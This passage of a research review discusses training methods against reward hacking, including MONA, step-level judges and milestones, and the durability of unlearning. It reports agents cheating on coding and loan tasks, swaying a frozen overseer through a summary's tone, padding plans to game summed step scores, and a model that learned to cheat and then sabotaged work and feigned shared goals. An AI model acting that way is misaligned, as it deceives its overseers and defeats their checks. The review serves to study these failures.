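MONA agents earn less of the measured reward almost by definition, since they don't optimize the total reward. In the coding and loan tasks, this was no real loss, because the reward they missed came from cheating.

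Judging each action can remove good plans that the overseer wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval, so MONA would be unlikely to teach it. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they considered detectable enough to fix case by case.

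How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends on the overseer. With perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting state, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better than it would by imitating the expert.

The experiments provide little evidence about how much performance a strong model would lose under MONA. In the coding task, Gemini was prompted to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, because it could already solve such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn. MONA restored an ability that the prompt had suppressed, which may be easier than teaching a new one.

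A developer can also choose a setting between MONA and ordinary training by judging each action on the rewards from the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally improved performance but led to more cheating. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. But to choose a safe horizon, a developer would have to know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes.

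### Can an overseer judge a step in advance?

MONA depends on an overseer who can estimate how useful a step will be without seeing what it leads to. In the main Camera Dropbox runs, the overseer was as good as possible. Its approval came from a solved version of the game that counted a second box as a mistake, so the approval reflected the result the designers wanted.

When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, they could still find horizons at which the agent performed well without cheating, though noisier approval required a longer horizon. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval. It seems that the agent is safer because of the short horizon and competent because of the approval.

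The coding and loan tasks are better evidence that MONA can work without an overseer that can detect the exploit. Neither the model that scored the tests nor the loan monitor could detect it, yet MONA prevented it in both tasks.

Letting the overseer see what happens next, as a way to improve its judgment, brought the cheating back in one version of the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as approval. The agent quickly learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues expect similar trouble if the overseer consults a prediction market. Traders might spot the hidden nationality, predict a high reward and so raise the approval, without anyone telling the overseer why.

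Heath tried replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended play and to cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. The pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most used a single random seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything may also be unable to cheat. The cheating classifier also needs examples labeled as cheating, so it lacks MONA's main advantage, which is that MONA works on exploits nobody has noticed.

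*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, scores each agent by the harmonic mean of its task success rate $C$ and its rate of avoiding attacks $A$, which is $2CA/(C+A)$. An agent that avoids attacks by doing nothing therefore scores zero. If we put Heath's rates for intended play and for not cheating into the same formula, the agent with the learned overseer scores about 21 out of 100 and the one with the ideal overseer scores nearly 100.

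Existing safety judges can also do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. *StepGuard* (2026) tested how well three open safety models of 7 or 8 billion parameters detect unsafe agent steps. On one benchmark, their F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe steps a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct, ranged from 77 to 82 out of 100. On the other, they were 0, 10 and 26. The benchmarks' names suggest that the easier one comes from AgentHarm, where users ask for something harmful, and the harder one from AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in data the agent reads. If so, the gap is probably because sending an email or paying a bill looks harmless unless the judge identifies who asked for it. Training an agent against such a judge would leave many of those actions unpenalized.

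### Gaming the step scores

Even when a judge scores individual steps accurately, an agent can exploit the way training combines the scores. If training adds them up, the agent can offset one terrible step with several good-looking ones. For example, a plan with two steps that score 0.8 each totals 1.6, while a padded plan with three steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 totals 2.8.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research that identified this summing as a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Valuing a step by the lowest of the scores that follow, instead of their sum, reduced the problem substantially. In the example, the padded plan then gets 0.1 and the short one 0.8. Using the minimum also fits a safety goal better, because one harmful action can ruin a run. But it doesn't help when the judge gives the harmful action a high score.

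Milestones are meant to make step scores harder to game. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, trained agents that operate phone apps through the screen. A language model reads a successful run and lists checkpoints, such as clicking the search button. A program then compares a description of each action with the next checkpoint and gives a reward if they are similar enough. The agent can't skip checkpoints, and a failed run earns partial credit for the ones it reached. The milestone reward shrinks during training, so the final result counts for more over time.

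The figures are the percentages of tasks completed with two sizes of Qwen model. The training tasks came from AndroidWorld, and MobileMiniWob++ was used to test whether the skill carried over to other tasks.

| Training signal | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.1 | 32.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Final result | 26.7 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
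| A model's score for each step | 27.5 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| Milestones | 31.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Milestones did best in every test, while neither of the other two signals was consistently better than the other. Zheng and colleagues emphasize the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, where the success rate was 19.0% with milestones, 9.5% with outcome rewards and 14.3% with no training. But those percentages fit a set of 21 tasks, which would mean four successes with milestones, two with outcome rewards and three with no training.

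These are all rates of task success, so they don't show whether milestones make an agent behave better. Milestones might not, because they come from runs that passed the final check, and when the agent finds a shorter route, the language model rewrites them to match. If the shortcut is an exploit that fools the final check, its steps can become milestones, and training will then reward the agent for each one.

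### Working out the bad step from the result

Labels for individual actions are expensive, so it would help if a judge could learn to find bad steps from results alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, tests whether it can. The judge model reads a complete run, reasons about it, marks each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the run succeeded. Training rewards it only for predicting the outcome correctly.

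This worked very well in mathematics. With 3,200 labeled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2. On agent tasks, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. F1 and accuracy are different measures, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. But a judge that misplaces the first error about half the time is a poor basis for penalizing actions.

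An inequality in the paper explains the difference:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is how much information the judge's written reasoning $Z$ contains about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what was already in the model's internal state $R$ before it began to reason. $D$ is whether the run succeeded, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term on the right is large when the judge can't guess the result without reasoning. The second term depends on the judge's error rate $P_e$ and is small when its predictions are accurate. The last term is the uncertainty about the result that remains once you know whether each step was right.

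In mathematics, that last term is close to zero because a solution with no wrong steps nearly always has the right answer. Agents often fail because they leave out a necessary action, which makes the term large. A judge can then learn to predict results well without learning much about the steps.

One older Qwen model took such a shortcut even in mathematics. Its predictions of success improved quickly, but its step labels improved at first and then got worse.

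The problem should be worse for safety than for the errors in this study. If labels record only whether the agent completed the task, a run that succeeds by an unsafe route is labeled a success. A judge trained on such labels could learn to treat the unsafe step as a good one.

### Safe actions compared with safe runs

Most safety training for agents scores whole runs. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) explains that this is because labels for the correct action at each step are usually unavailable. It uses a language model to score each complete run, then applies the update only to the agent's own text, excluding tool outputs.

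Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches most directly. They trained some household agents on pairs of single actions, and others on pairs of whole runs, one safe and one unsafe, and by imitation of runs that were both safe and successful. Every figure is a percentage of all tasks.

| Training | Completed | Completed safely | Completed, new target objects | Completed safely, new target objects |
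| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6 | 3.1 | 80.3 | 4.8 |
| Prefer safe runs to unsafe ones | 65.6 | 0.0 | 74.8 | 7.5 |
| The same, with pairs matched for task success | 59.4 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.3 |
| Imitate safe runs | 59.4 | 21.9 | 75.5 | 43.4 |
| Prefer the safe action at the decisive step | 59.4 | 28.1 | 69.4 | 46.9 |

Training the model to prefer safe runs to unsafe ones barely helped. Two runs of the same task differ in dozens of ways unrelated to safety, and the training signal covers all of them. Matching the pairs for task success didn't solve this. When two runs share everything up to one action, the whole signal applies to that action.

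But imitation did nearly as well. The percentages in the first two columns are consistent with a set of 32 tasks, in which case the difference between 28.1% and 21.9% would be nine tasks against seven. Imitation selects its examples based on whole runs, but it supplies a target for every action in them. Its failures were also different. When asked to put a peach on a dirty plate, the imitating agent correctly wiped the plate but then kept placing the peach without ever declaring the task done.

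Even the best method left much of the unsafe behavior in place. In the first test, fewer than half of the trained agent's completed tasks were done safely (28.1 out of 59.4). With new target objects, about two-thirds were, but the agent completed fewer tasks than the untrained agent.

The method relies on programmed safety rules to detect each violation, sometimes only after the task has ended. A critic model then finds the step responsible and explains what went wrong. Because the critic works in hindsight, the agent might learn to act on information it couldn't have had at that step. Lee and colleagues therefore discard any pair in which the safe action makes sense only given the critic's explanation. But when the rules miss a violation, the method has nothing to train on, and MONA is meant for those cases.

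Pinpointing the action may also matter less than having a safety signal at all. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), language models play small grid games and, between rounds, write down what they have learned about hazards. Models told only whether something dangerous had happened in a game ended up behaving the same way as models told which step was dangerous, at most one round later. Models that saw only the ordinary reward did much worse. In a boat race, they first followed the safe course, then reasoned their way into exploiting the reward.

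Those games are small enough that a model can work out which step was dangerous, and the model's weights never change. A real agent's run can contain hundreds of actions, so a single bit would be much harder to interpret. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the benefit credited to judging actions may come from judging safety separately from success.

### Deleting the bad actions

Developers sometimes judge single actions only to clean up training examples. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested whether this works. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated about 1,000 tool-use runs that included harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them and then gave it opportunities to leak confidential information.

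| Training examples | Leaked information |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.6% |
| Runs with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same runs with the harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |
| Runs written to be harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Deleting the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the tendency is spread through the whole run, perhaps in the choice or order of the harmless actions. But more than half of the increase also appeared with runs that never contained any harm, so much of it has some other cause. The leak test used a single prompt, and the rates might differ with another.

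Deleting a harmful action is also weaker than penalizing it, because deletion removes an example of the action but doesn't train the model against it. Dixit used only imitation training, so the experiment doesn't show that penalizing the same actions during reinforcement learning would fail.

### Safety training that stops at the chat window

Training an agent to get results can also undo safety that it learned in conversation. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that reinforcement learning for web search made instruction-tuned models' search queries up to 68.6% less safe under one test condition. Instruction tuning normally teaches models to refuse harmful requests.

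Yang and colleagues repaired this by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that controls how safe its queries are, and penalizing activity that moved toward the harmful end. This restored the original level of safety without lowering accuracy, even though the training questions were all harmless. The penalty is a form of process supervision that needs no judge to read the queries. A model might in time learn to write harmful queries without activating that direction, much as models learn to keep a plan out of their written reasoning.

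Safety training on agent tasks may be more durable. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained tool-using agents on pairs of whole runs, which a model scored for safety using a list of each task's risks. The safety gains could survive later training for helpfulness.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks and trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including sabotage and pretending to share its developers' goals. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehavior persisted in agentic tasks.

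The chat training changed the model's behavior only in situations like those it covered. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Scoring every sentence of the training conversations might not have helped, because none of them put the model in charge of a codebase.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which presents the cheating as acceptable during training. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but this no longer leads to sabotage and deception.

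## Does either kind of training remove the ability from the model's weights?

Neither kind of training is likely to remove an ability the model already has when training starts. Outcome and process supervision both score what the model produces, and many different settings of the weights can produce the same behavior. Once the behavior scores well, further training tends to change the weights little, even if they still contain whatever produced the old behavior.

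In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can keep an ability in its weights even after it is trained to imitate a model that never had it. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities for every next token, on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. These probabilities give more detailed feedback than any judge's score. Yet when both models were retrained on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. The result was the same when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

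A randomly initialized network trained to copy the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both copies had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must come from their starting weights.

### How to read a relearning test

Relearning is the strongest general test for residual capability. A tester retrains the model briefly on related material and compares its recovery with that of a model that never had the ability. Suppose a model scored 70% on four-choice questions before unlearning, and the two curves look like this:

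| Retraining steps | Unlearned model | Model that never had the ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26% | 25% |
| 10 | 55% | 27% |
| 50 | 66% | 35% |
| 200 | 69% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 68% |

At 50 steps, the unlearned model is 31 points ahead. It reaches 55% in 10 steps, while the other model needs 200, because most of the ability was still in the unlearned model's weights. The first and last rows show almost no difference, because both models start near chance and eventually learn the material. Full recovery after 1,000 steps would therefore be little evidence on its own that the unlearned model had kept the ability.

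If the two curves matched, the model would have passed this test. A curve below the control's would be harder to interpret, because unlearning can damage a network so that it learns anything slowly.

A suitable control model often doesn't exist. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that doesn't need one. Deeb and Roger had a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal the date of another, so any improvement on the held-out facts must come from knowledge the model still had.

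For facts from the model's original training, retraining restored accuracy on the held-out questions to at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining. This held for all three methods tested: gradient ascent with a retain loss, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which pushes internal activity toward noise. The ratio somewhat overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original scored 70%, a model at 88% of that would score about 62%, which is 81% of the way from chance to the original score.

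Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. For invented birthdays, recovery was below 35% with the first two methods, though still high with RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would give. Benchmarks that train models on invented facts, as *R-TOFU* does, may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

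The test needs facts where knowing some doesn't help with the others, which makes it hard to apply to a skill like programming. It could also miss facts that are hidden separately in different parts of the network.

### Knowledge left in hidden states

Relearning shows that something survived, but not where it is. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues looked for it in hidden states, the internal activity from which a model computes its next token. Their analysis starts with the last step of that computation. The model multiplies its final hidden state $R$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving $R$ in some direction $v$ raises all the scores equally, information stored along $v$ has no effect on the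 output.

Let $S$ be the sensitive content, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the next token. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position of the hidden state along $v$ for a given $S$, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the random variation around it. Finally, let $\varepsilon$ measure how unevenly a move of one unit along $v$ changes the token scores. If that variation is normally distributed and independent of the text and the sensitive content, then

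$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12 \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $N$ is entropy power, which equals the variance when $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. If that variance is 9, $\tau^2$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the output contains at most about 0.001 bits of information about $S$, while the hidden state contains at least 1.7 bits. Changing $W$ can reduce the information in the output to zero without affecting the information in the hidden state.

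The theorem shows that a model could hide knowledge this way, not that real models do. Its lower bound is also weaker than it looks because, unlike the upper bound, it isn't conditioned on the prompt. Hidden states encode the question, and different questions have different answers, so a model's hidden states would contain information about $S$ even if the model had never learned the answers. If $S$ has a limited number of possible values, as a year does, the entropy power is zero and the lower bound guarantees nothing.

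Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix for each layer of an unlearned model to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest. On invented biographies, news articles and hazardous biology, the matrices usually recovered more of the forgotten information than the model's own outputs did. For example, when asked the year of a party mentioned in the news, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the matrix at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

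Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report the same probe on a model that never saw the material. For their 7-billion-parameter model, each matrix has about 131 million weights, so it could learn a lot from the training questions. The biographies contain 20 questions about each author, and a random split would put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. One fact about an author can help a probe guess another. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using unrelated facts.

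Their proposed fix, PARS, trains the model against the probes:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big).$$

The first two terms are the usual forget and retain losses. In the third, $\phi^*$ is the best set of probes for the current weights, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ is their total loss over the chosen layers $L_p$. Because of the minus sign, training favors hidden states from which even the best probes do badly.

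PARS uses NPO as its forget loss, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the term PARS adds. After 75 steps of relearning on news articles, the score for reproducing text word for word was 26.8 with PARS and 41.5 with NPO, and the score for answering factual questions was 45.3 with PARS and 50.1 with NPO. On the invented biographies, both methods ended at 20.4, although PARS had started lower.

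The paper also claims reductions of 61% and 19% on the news articles relative to SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, but its results table shows 35% and 10%. PARS took two hours longer to train than NPO and used 15% to 50% more memory.

### Is decodable information a usable ability?

A model can't necessarily use information that a probe can decode from its hidden states. Training the probe creates a mapping from the hidden state to the answer, which the model itself may lack. Someone with the weights can train such a probe, but a user who can only send prompts can't.

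In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) give an example where decoding the information gained an attacker nothing. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 held-out test questions. They then had a much weaker model suggest answers and asked the Qwen model whether each one was right. When the true answer was on the list, the Qwen model picked it 90.8% of the time, so it had kept the facts. But over all 159 questions, this procedure was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for taking the weaker model's most common suggestion.

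A probe that detected Perl in an edited model's hidden states would not show that the model could still program in it. Writing a working program requires applying many pieces of knowledge in the right order, and Proud and Fram note that an edited model can keep producing plausible syntax long after its programs stop running.

A probe can also miss knowledge that is easy to recover. Deeb and Roger point out that simple linear probes find little in models unlearned with RMU, although jailbreaks still extract the information. The knowledge is in the weights but doesn't appear in the hidden states until something changes how the model processes the question. Relearning therefore better shows what an attacker could recover, while probes are more useful for locating the information.

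### Relearning results by method

RMU has the worst record. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an attack in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. A model can't learn those capabilities from unrelated examples, so there is little need for a control model that was never trained on them to show that they were still in the weights.

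Proud and Fram found something similar when they used RMU to suppress Perl programming. When they edited one layer of the Qwen model, they could stop training with acceptable damage to its Python, Bash and general text in all five runs. But with 8 examples, all five models regained at least half of the Perl ability they had lost. The suppression was only partial to begin with, since the models had lost only a little over half of that ability. Editing all 36 layers had a larger effect but was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps.

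The evidence on NPO is mixed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* explains that standard NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights are enough to reverse the unlearning. But in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), NPO resisted relearning better than the other methods tested. With an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry, it stayed close to a model trained only on the retained data, while RMU with ordinary updates rebounded sharply. How long unlearning lasts seems to depend on the optimizer as well as the loss.

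Ordinary fine-tuning by a well-meaning user can also undo unlearning. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the reason for this fragility is still poorly understood.

Rounding can make unlearning look more durable than it is. Developers usually train in 32-bit precision and release models in a 16-bit format, which erases any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. When Proud and Fram retrained a Perl-suppressed model on 8 examples at a very low learning rate, 82% of the recovered Perl ability disappeared in 16-bit evaluation. At learning rates at least ten times higher, nearly all of it remained. A tester who tried only the very low rate would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning was durable.

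### Copying the behavior into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues' first experiment suggests a remedy, which is to suppress the ability and then train a new network to copy the suppressed model. The new network learns from outputs alone and does not have the old ability in its weights. Lee and colleagues call this Unlearn-and-Distill. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the copy relearned the ability more slowly than the model it had copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

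How well the copy turns out depends on its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forbidden operations. A method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible did better, leaving 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the forbidden operations. The copy of the RMU model also relearned the forbidden operations more easily.

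Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which only partly erases the old one:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

UNDO shrinks the suppressed model's weights, adds random noise $N$, and then repairs the damage by training further on the suppressed model's outputs. With $\alpha = 0$ the old weights are unchanged, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ noise replaces them completely. Larger values of $\alpha$ slowed relearning but made the repair take more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining with perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

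These figures come from small models and artificial tasks. UNDO also slowed relearning in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model tested with questions about hazardous knowledge, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

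### Leaving the data out

Filtering the training data keeps a model from acquiring the ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to select suspicious documents, and in one version they then used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute and did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

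The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. This is still a modest amount of computing, about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good training data may be the attacker's main obstacle. The hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they drew on reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

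Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. To restore the model's medical knowledge to the unfiltered level, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The advantage over RMU grew with model size.

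Filtering depends on good labels, and a developer who discovers a problem after training has to train the model again from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) addresses the labeling problem by confining what the model learns from flagged text to a designated set of weights, which the developer can then remove. Labels always miss some unwanted text, but that text also mainly updated the designated weights during training. When the labels contained errors, the method removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did.

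A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' models answered questions about biological threats well when given a relevant passage. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for habits. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents. Reward hacking is similar, because a model can discover it during reinforcement learning without having read about it.

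### Relearning in image generators

Erased concepts can return to an image generator when someone fine-tunes it on unrelated pictures. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used several methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion, then taught each resulting model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. A model can't learn to draw guns from those photographs, so any guns that reappear must come from what it retained.

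The table gives percentage success rates for producing a gun before and after this fine-tuning. SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, freezes 30 attention heads (small units that combine information from different parts of the input) while it erases the concept.

| Method | Basic test, before | Basic test, after | Adversarial attack, before | Adversarial attack, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
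| ESD | 2 | 24 | 20 | 51 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 36 | 48 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 10 | 48 |
| SHACE, nothing frozen | 0 | 34 | 4 | 44 |
| SHACE, random heads frozen | 2 | 4 | 34 | 42 |
| SHACE, least stable heads frozen | 0 | 4 | 28 | 38 |
| SHACE, most stable heads frozen | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Li and colleagues attribute SHACE's durability to freezing the heads that change least during fine-tuning. The last four rows only partly support this. Freezing random heads, or even the least stable ones, prevented recovery on the basic test just as well. Models with the most stable heads frozen did better under attack, but mostly because they had resisted the attack better before fine-tuning.

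Like the methods that best resisted completing half-finished images, SHACE trains on noisy pictures of the concept. But when nothing was frozen, its performance on the basic test fell more than any other method's in the table. Training on those intermediate states is evidently not enough to make erasure last.

*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports an odder failure, in which a fine-tuned model drew an erased concept when asked for something else, such as a car when asked for an airplane. ESD, UCE and two other methods had this problem on at least one task, while three methods appeared robust. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), fine-tuning models on pictures of the erased concept quickly brought it back. This attack is stronger but gives weaker evidence about what the model retained, because the pictures also teach the concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE offers no guarantee against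 deliberate relearning.

### Training the internal activity

Developers can also train a model's internal activity directly, rather than supervising its final outputs or visible steps, using methods such as RMU, PARS and circuit breaking. Circuit breaking pushes the activity that harmful text produces in a direction unrelated to the original one. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activity to bring out unwanted behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

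These methods can catch knowledge that never appears in an output, but internal activity, like output, depends on the weights. A small change to the weights may be enough to redirect that activity, and another small change could undo the effect. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. When Rathi and Radford retrained models that had undergone RMU, the models recovered the lost ability almost immediately.

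Unlike filtering, activation-level training with circuit breaking kept models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Combining the two therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

The best evidence that targeting activity can improve durability comes from PARS. The model trained with PARS relearned less than the one trained with NPO on the news articles, but it had no advantage on the biographies, and both models still recovered a good deal.

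### What the comparisons hold fixed

None of these relearning experiments compares outcome supervision with process supervision. Lee and colleagues hold the output signal fixed and change the starting weights. PARS and NPO share a forget loss and differ mainly in the added penalty on hidden states. The versions of SHACE differ in which weights can change during training. Filtering and RMU differ in several ways, including the data, the compute and when the developer intervenes. The image studies by Li and colleagues and *Unstable Unlearning* don't include generators trained on scores for finished images.

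The missing experiment would start from one model with an unwanted ability, suppress it equally well with each kind of supervision, and then retrain both versions on the same data. A model that never had the ability would be the baseline.

Choosing a baseline is harder for habits such as cheating on tests. Any capable coding agent can edit a test file, so researchers need to measure how readily a penalized agent starts doing so again, compared with an equally skilled agent that never learned to cheat. If both were trained on tasks with exploitable tests, and the penalized agent returned to cheating after 50 steps while the other took 500 to start, the penalty would have suppressed the habit without removing it.
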